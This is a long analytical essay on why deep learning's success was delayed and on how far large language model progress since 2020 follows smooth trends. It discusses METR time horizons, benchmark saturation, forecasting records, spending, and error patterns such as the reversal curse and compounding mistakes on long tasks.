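The simplest explanation for the long delay is that computers were too slow and data sets too small. AlexNet does about 2,000 times as many multiplications per image as LeNet 5, and it processed around 90 times as many images in training, counting repeats. Training it therefore took roughly 200,000 times as much computation. LeNet 5 took 20 days to train on a 1995 workstation, so AlexNet would have taken something like 10,000 years on that machine. Simard and colleagues estimated that computers were about 30 times faster by 2003, which would still have meant a few centuries of training. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) puts the gain in computing power since the early 1990s at a factor of a million, and counts it among the remedies for vanishing gradients, though not a fundamental one.

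*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains why hardware held back neural networks more than their rivals. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Training a network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which can largely be done in parallel. Ordinary processors are badly suited to this work because they carry out instructions more or less one at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel. But symbolic AI ran well on them, and it had its own programming languages, LISP and Prolog, which were awkward for writing networks.

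Companies and laboratories tried to build special machines, but Hooker says that most parallel computers of the 1980s and early 1990s favoured logic programming, and that the few promising neural network chips died out because too few customers wanted them. Designing a new chip takes two or three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million. Gamers paid for the development of graphics processors (GPUs), which happened to suit neural networks too. In 2012, one team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs, which showed how poorly ordinary processors suited neural networks.

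The argument is persuasive, but Hooker takes it too far in saying that it simply wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. LeCun's group trained such a network, LeNet 5, on them in 20 days. Ordinary processors made these networks slow to train and kept them small. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, which makes it easy for supporters of any failed idea to blame the machines.

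The hardware lottery can also make a method look too good. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the lottery speeds up whatever suits present machines and may hold back better ideas that don't. A curve of performance against time or money therefore partly reflects how well a method fits the available chips, which is a reason to plot performance against the number of calculations instead.

Some researchers would say that ideas were missing too. AlexNet used a new kind of unit, the rectified linear unit, whose slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the gradient does not shrink as it passes through. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a network of these units learned about six times faster than one with the usual S-shaped units. They also used dropout, which switches off half the units at random during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. But Hooker says that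 most of the algorithms had been in place for decades. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it could exploit large data sets and faster computers.

The 2010 experiment supports them up to a point, since backpropagation was by then, in the words of Cireşan and colleagues, an "ancient algorithm". But they also made two choices that mattered a good deal. Their units had an S-shaped response that LeCun had recommended years before, with a maximum slope of 1.14 instead of 0.25. They drew the starting weights at random between −0.05 and 0.05. With 1,000 units per layer, each step back then multiplies the typical size of the gradient by about:

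√(1,000 × 0.05²/3) × 1.14 ≈ 1.04

Over nine steps the gradient grows by about half, at least at the start of training, so it does not vanish. With the older units and the same weights, the factor per step would have been about 0.23, and the gradient would have shrunk to around two millionths of its original size. The vanishing gradient was therefore a real defect in how people usually set up deep networks, but fixing it took only a small change to the units and the starting weights. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a general rule for choosing the starting weights in 2010, though mathematicians could have worked it out in 1991.

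Neglect by other researchers probably mattered less than supporters of neural networks tend to think. CUDA arrived in 2007 and the ImageNet contest in 2010, and AlexNet won the contest in 2012, so prejudice could have caused little delay once both were available. Benchmarks also limited the effect of prejudice. Koch and Peterson describe how American government funders pushed AI researchers from the late 1980s to compete for a single score on fixed data sets. AlexNet's eleven-point lead on such a benchmark was hard to dispute.

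But the neglect of neural networks may have delayed the data and the ideas. Few people would spend years collecting a million labelled photographs while the popular methods could not make good use of them. Support vector machines, for example, compare pairs of examples, and 1.2 million images make about 700 billion pairs. If more people had worked on deep networks in the 1990s, someone might well have found the rule for setting starting weights sooner. Hardware seems to explain why AlexNet could not have existed in 1995 or 2003, while neglect and the missing ideas may explain why nobody had shown more convincingly by then that something like it would work.

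### What each test would have said

These verdicts use only the evidence that people had at the time:

| Year | Smooth returns | Remaining errors | Lakatos's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Pass, for digits | Fail, for deep and recurrent networks | Progressive |
| 2000 | Pass, for digits | Fail for deep networks, pass for LSTM | Progressive, but with a stronger rival |
| 2005 | Pass, for digits | Fail for deep networks, pass for LSTM | Degenerating |
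| 2010 | Pass, for digits and small speech tests | Pass | Progressive |

In 1995 the evidence on handwritten digits was good. LeCun's group had reduced its error from 1.7% to 0.9% as it enlarged its networks and training data. It had also plotted error against the number of training examples, as Cortes had done in 1993, and had correctly concluded that it needed bigger networks. Nobody had such curves for photographs, so this evidence covered only a small part of the goal. The remaining errors looked hard to fix, because Hochreiter's analysis gave a mathematical reason why more training would not help with long sequences or many layers.

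The programme was progressive in 1995 by Lakatos's test. TD-Gammon had surprised people, and LeCun and his colleagues ended their comparison with the risky prediction that the advantage of neural networks would "become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". AlexNet confirmed the prediction 17 years later.

By 2000 the cheque reader was a commercial success and LSTM had removed the error on long sequences, at least in puzzles. LeNet 5 made fewer mistakes when trained on 60,000 digits than on 30,000 or 15,000, so its accuracy had not levelled off. But support vector machines had caught up on digits and were doing well at classifying documents, where networks had no special advantage. A follower of Lakatos would have called the network programme progressive but expected more of the new predictions to come from support vector machines.

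The verdicts for 2005 are the most misleading. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had set a record error rate of 0.4% on handwritten digits, using a simple convolutional network, more realistic distortions of the images and hundreds of passes through the data. This result counts in favour of smooth returns, since more data and computing had again reduced the error. It counts for little by Lakatos's standard, because a better score on a ten-year-old test is hardly a novel fact. The programme had little else to show for the previous five years, and its rival had matched its best-known success. The rival had not matched LSTM or TD-Gammon, so Lakatos's conditions for giving up a programme were not quite met, but few people would have defended the programme on those grounds. A funding agency that dropped neural networks in 2005 would have done so a year before the recovery began.

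Neural networks stalled mostly because of an obstacle outside the research programme. Even so, Branahl's category of stagnant programmes would not have justified continuing with them, because a rival was doing better. Their later success illustrates unusually well Feyerabend's question about why one should not wait a little longer.

In 2010 all three tests were favourable. Error on digits fell steadily as Cireşan and colleagues enlarged their networks from two to five hidden layers, though each step removed only three to six errors in 10,000 images, about the size of the sampling error. More computing and better settings had removed the supposed defect of deep networks. Hinton's group had predicted that deep networks would learn useful features of speech as well as images, and the early results supported this. Most computer vision researchers still paid little attention until the ImageNet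 result in 2012.

The test of remaining errors misled people longest. It correctly showed that the usual recurrent networks lacked something, and that diagnosis led directly to LSTM. But for deep networks, people mistook a theorem about certain units and weights for a limit on the whole method, much as they had with perceptrons. The test of smooth returns would have helped most, since its result was favourable on all four dates. Even so, it would have justified only a modest bet, because support vector machines were also improving on digits, and no curve for digits could have shown that networks would win by so much on photographs.

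### A measurement that could have shown it earlier

Handwritten digits were a poor test by the late 1990s, because the error rates of several methods were within a few tenths of a percentage point of one another and of the human rate, which LeCun's group estimated at 0.2%. Comparing the methods on a harder task, and plotting error and training time against the number of examples, would have been more useful. Speech was an obvious choice, since researchers already had hundreds of hours of transcribed telephone calls. The slopes of the curves would have been better evidence of future progress than which method was ahead on 60,000 images.

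With little effort, researchers could also have measured the average size of the gradient in each layer before training started. They could then have changed the units and the starting weights until that size stayed about the same from layer to layer, before concluding anything about depth. Glorot and Bengio did essentially this in 2010.

That would have left the question Cireşan and colleagues asked, which was whether deep networks just needed more training. Their networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card, which would have taken about three days on an ordinary 2010 processor. They estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower when people first tested networks on MNIST. At that speed, the same run would have taken roughly two months, about twice as long as LeCun's group spent training its best system in 1995. It would also have needed enough memory for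 up to 12 million weights and the better method of distorting images that Simard and colleagues published in 2003. The late 1990s may therefore have been slightly too early. By 2003, on a machine 30 times faster than a 1995 workstation, the run would have taken a few days.

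## Large language models since 2020: have returns stayed smooth?

Large language models are neural networks that learn by backpropagation, so they belong to the programme that recovered in 2012. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote passable paragraphs but was unreliable at multiplying two-digit numbers. People have argued ever since about whether language models would gain the remaining abilities, often without specifying which abilities they meant.

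### A named task, or nearly all office work

Sometimes the goal is to master a specific task, such as solving competition mathematics problems. Anyone can define such a task in advance, collect examples and count the errors.

Other people mean something far broader, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually exact definition. The system must be on general sale, cost at most five times as much as the human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer in both groups was 80%. Assuming it happens,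 the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039. Combining the medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050.

No test covers every occupation, so nobody has a curve for the broad goal. People extend curves for narrower tasks and assume the other tasks are similar.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. They come to each task cold, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program checks the results. For each model,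 METR fits a curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve puts the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the half-minute is only an illustration. Still, GPT-5's 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks it can complete almost every time.

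On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its average success rate isn't its chance of success on each task.

### Doubling times

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
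| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Going from 9 seconds to 40 hours takes about 14 doublings, or one every five or six months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way.

Growth in AI time horizons has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. By then the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the historical rate.

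The difference matters a good deal for forecasts. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings. That is 20 months at the latest pace and more than three years at the old one.

### What the task set can and cannot measure

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough for the newest models. In January 2026, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The newest models still failed few of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

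METR (2026), a note from March, shows how fragile the long horizons were. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but only about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning tasks, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it had not trained on. Under METR's formula, failing easy tasks can also raise a model's horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy ones, which flattened its curve and pushed up the 50% point. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this meant better performance.

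The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. The human times for the new, longer tasks are also mostly estimates.

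The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2023 and 2024 may have come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, but that can't explain the rapid growth since 2025, which happened at longer times.

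METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents did on research tasks that its staff had given them. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The best models have about the same success rate on METR tasks that would take a person a whole working week.

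In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

The gap in level seems real. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because employees decide what to delegate. If they hand over harder or vaguer work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. Measuring the trend properly would require testing each new model on the same sample of real assignments.

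### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further progress. Benchmarks now saturate very quickly. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas of theoretical physics. The answers had to be unpublished and impossible to guess. Most of the problems were adaptations of a recent calculation, such as a five-dimensional black hole problem redone in four dimensions. A typical problem would have taken a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

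| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra missed only one problem, which was to find the equation behind a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution to this problem involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". They first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions.

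Astra failed one problem in 50, so the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate on such problems runs from about 0.05% to 11%. A successor that made a tenth as many mistakes would probably score 50 out of 50, only one point more. The test can still rank the weaker models, but it can't show whether the leading ones are improving smoothly. It also measures little of the broad goal, because a physicist has to find a worthwhile problem before calculating anything.

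GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

A measure with no maximum score would avoid this problem. For instance, researchers could have models choose the experiments in open-ended AI research tasks, use the same coding agent to run them every time, and compare how much computing power each model needs to reach a given result. The measure would still show improvement if a later model needed only a twentieth of the computing power that the best human expert needs.

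Such a test would also be more relevant to the broad goal, because choosing what to try next is closer to a researcher's whole job than carrying out a given calculation. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how to score the results.

### One curve or several

METR plots horizons against dates, but a date is not an input, and the mix of inputs has changed a great deal since 2020.

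GPT-3 improved on its predecessors mainly through more pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups fitted their loss curves to pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. o1 also wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI's graphs showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising fairly steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of the compute used while answering.

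One could call all this a single method with several inputs. The models are still transformers trained by gradient descent. Chess programmers added knowledge as well as speed between Belle and Deep Blue, and it would be odd to say they changed methods each time. On this view, companies spend each extra dollar wherever it helps most, and the overall curve is what matters.

Progress can also be seen as a series of methods, each of which levels off. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretrained model when it came out in February 2025, scored 37% on a mathematics exam where the older GPT-4o scored 9%, so more pretraining still helped. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 87%. Reinforcement learning may have limits of its own. If it began with 1% of the training compute (an invented figure), a company could increase that amount fiftyfold by giving it half of the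 compute budget. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the whole budget, so one would expect rapid progress followed by a slowdown.

The shorter doubling times since 2024 fit the burst, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. ryan_greenblatt noted in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought no very large jumps, which is evidence against a sudden burst. He had seen a reasonable case for expecting time horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two.

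Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Pretraining on text of every kind did not favor such tasks. The shift toward reinforcement learning may therefore have steepened the curves for mathematics and coding more than those for other work, which would help explain why results on METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal ones have diverged.

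Researcher effort has changed too, because AI systems now do part of the research. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this had sped up progress at the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since that date. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of this but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

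Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress can speed up because more research is being done or because each bit of research achieves more, as happened when reinforcement learning began to work. He adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

To settle whether this is one curve, somebody would have to change one input while keeping everything else fixed, as Ken Thompson did with Belle. AI companies surely have such curves for their largest models, but they publish few. Without them, METR's trend is evidence about the field as a whole, like the steady rise in Go ratings across two changes of method. The curves available in 2020 covered only pretraining. Anyone who extended them and expected great progress was right, but partly because of an input those curves did not include.

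### Forecasts made in advance

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters. Two were about how well language models would score on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from American school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the best score was about 44%.

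The forecasters expected a gradual rise on both and were much too cautious, especially about MATH, where they did not expect a score of 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached it in June 2022, after extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva solved 34% of the problems with a single answer each, and 50% when it wrote many answers and submitted the most common one. So compute spent while answering was already raising scores a lot two years before o1, which was scoring about 95% by September 2024.

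In METR's first chart, the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and the long-run doubling time was seven months. Extending that trend for 18 months gives a forecast of about six hours for September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached about 40.

Others expected the curve to bend upwards sooner than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, projected a path for 80% horizons. In the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), commenters compared the scenario with GPT-5's results that August, including those on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. They found the models well behind the scenario.

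| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: MATH by June 2022 | 13% | 50% | too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: MMLU by June 2022 | 57% | 68% | too low |
| METR's trend, March 2025: 50% horizon in September 2026 | 6 hours | about 40 hours | too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 85% | 75% in mid-August | too high |
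| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 80% horizon at the end of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026: 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | probably too low |

The experts in the last row gave their answers between 20 April and 11 May. During that period, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that accounted for most of the growth the experts expected for the whole year. The median expert predicted that models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Mythos's successors would reach that horizon in about five months.

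A more specialised forecast was also too low. *Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though this set of tasks is nearly saturated too.

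These are only a few forecasts, and people tend to remember the striking ones. But the simple extrapolation in the table was too low, and a gradual rise predicted later progress poorly whenever a new input arrived. The forecasts that allowed for acceleration got the direction right but the timing wrong. The curves were therefore good evidence that progress on checkable tasks would continue, but poor evidence of how fast it would be.

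### The price of keeping it going

Using a model is cheap. Astra's 50 physics problems cost about $116 with web search, or $2.33 each, for work that might take an expert a day. The cost of such tasks is far below the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These totals overstate the cost of training better models, because some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing and much of the rest is for serving customers, but they are the best public guide to how fast the industry is adding computing power.

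An increase of 80% a year can't last long. By 2030 it would bring the four companies' spending to about $7.8 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the current output of the US economy. The Next Web (2026) reports that the boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by October 2026, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year chips give 40% more computing power for the same money, and that longer horizons come entirely from more computing power. Computing power now grows about 2.5-fold a year, because spending rises 80% and chips improve 40%. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, only the 40% growth from chips would remain, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 10. Lengthening the horizon from a working week to a working year would then take more than four and a half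 years instead of 20 months. Better algorithms, or AI systems that speed up the research, could shorten that time.

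## Large language models since 2020: which errors went away and which remain

METR's time horizons show the length of tasks that language models can finish, but not why they fail at longer ones. Judging whether these failures will stop requires tracking particular errors over the years and finding out what removed them. An error that went away with larger models and more text was an ordinary one, but an error that took a change in training or an added tool to fix may have been of a new kind.

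### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a model was given the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Across a large set of real celebrities and their parents, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

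Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence giving a name before a film trains a model to predict the film from the name, but not the reverse.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. It attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most come up very rarely, so even the whole internet states many facts in only one order.

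Changing how a model is trained can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), which appeared two months after the original report, tested GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, a left-to-right model, scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama differently raised its score by about 70 points. Golovneva and colleagues also got large gains by training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

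The repair may be more limited than these scores suggest. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that it works only if training makes the model predict the name itself, and that models seem to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the new training supplies the missing examples without teaching models to infer one direction from the other. This limitation matters less when a model can look the fact up, because models can easily reverse a statement in their prompt.

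### School mathematics with altered wording

By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers at Apple suspected that the models had partly learned the wording. To test this, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, *GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). Most models did somewhat worse on these versions, though GPT-4o's score barely changed.

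Irrelevant details caused larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Details like this lowered the worst model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points, GPT-4o's by 32, and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by 17.5.

The Apple team concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But o1-preview came out only four months after GPT-4o and lost about half as much accuracy, so the weakness doesn't look like a limit that all such models share. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, whose wording it can't have memorised. This is indirect evidence, because those problems had no misleading details planted in them. Rerunning the original test on current models would be better evidence.

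### Three ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020. GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had used vastly more computing power to train it. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more computing power per puzzle.

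The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since released two harder ones:

| Test | Released | Leading models at or soon after release | Best score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | below 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's public results, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the top score on the two newer tests and ties for first on the oldest.

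ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra nearly finished the test in September.

Part of the last jump came from better memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when Astra could keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. But even 62.7% is far above the scores of that spring. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people.

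The low scores at each release are weak evidence of a new kind of error, because the designers deliberately chose puzzles that models of the time failed. Success on one test can also be a poor predictor of success on the next. For example, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first test and 5.8% on the third.

### Small mistakes on long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It will finish a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. With 99.9% reliability per step, it will finish 90% of the time. The 99% model would complete 95% of 5-step tasks but less than 1% of 500-step tasks, so occasional errors can make a model look as if it lacks an ability that long tasks require.

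This matters for the best-known claim that reasoning models have reached a limit, made in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study. It tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

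With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to slip. A constant error rate is enough to produce a sudden drop:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.5% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

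The same reasoning explains why giving the models the algorithm didn't help. If they already knew what to do and failed through slips, telling them again would make no difference.

Two of Apple's observations fit this explanation less well. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. With a constant error rate per move, the first mistake should come at about the same point on average in both puzzles.

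*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, identified a clear mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of the models' answers. That is less convincing, because at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. In a small trial, several models wrote a correct program for 15 disks, so they knew the method.

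Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both points with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Puzzle size was a poor guide to difficulty on solvable River Crossing puzzles, where the model solved 100 pairs with a boat for four but had great difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three.

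The most detailed explanation of the collapse is in Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. When a model works through a long row of similar symbols, it pays slightly too much attention to the wrong ones. These small errors add up, and once they pass a threshold the model writes a wrong token. In one simple case, the formula for accuracy on a task of length c is:

a = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

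Here r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If accuracy is 99% at length 100, it falls to 68% at length 200 and 25% at length 400. If errors were independent, it would be 98% and 96% at those lengths. Accuracy can therefore fall much faster than in the usual per-step calculation, even without any new kind of error.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks and three models, with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in almost every case. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a rule for choosing the disk at every move. Accuracy fell in the same way as before, although the model had nothing left to work out. When prompted to label each digit with its place value, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

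Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated Apple's approach with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, and again found abrupt drops. They take this abruptness as a sign that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning. But a steady rate of slips is enough to produce an abrupt drop, as the table above shows.

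Other researchers got rid of the collapse without using a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. The system asked for one move at a time and chose each by a vote among several answers. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time.

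### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

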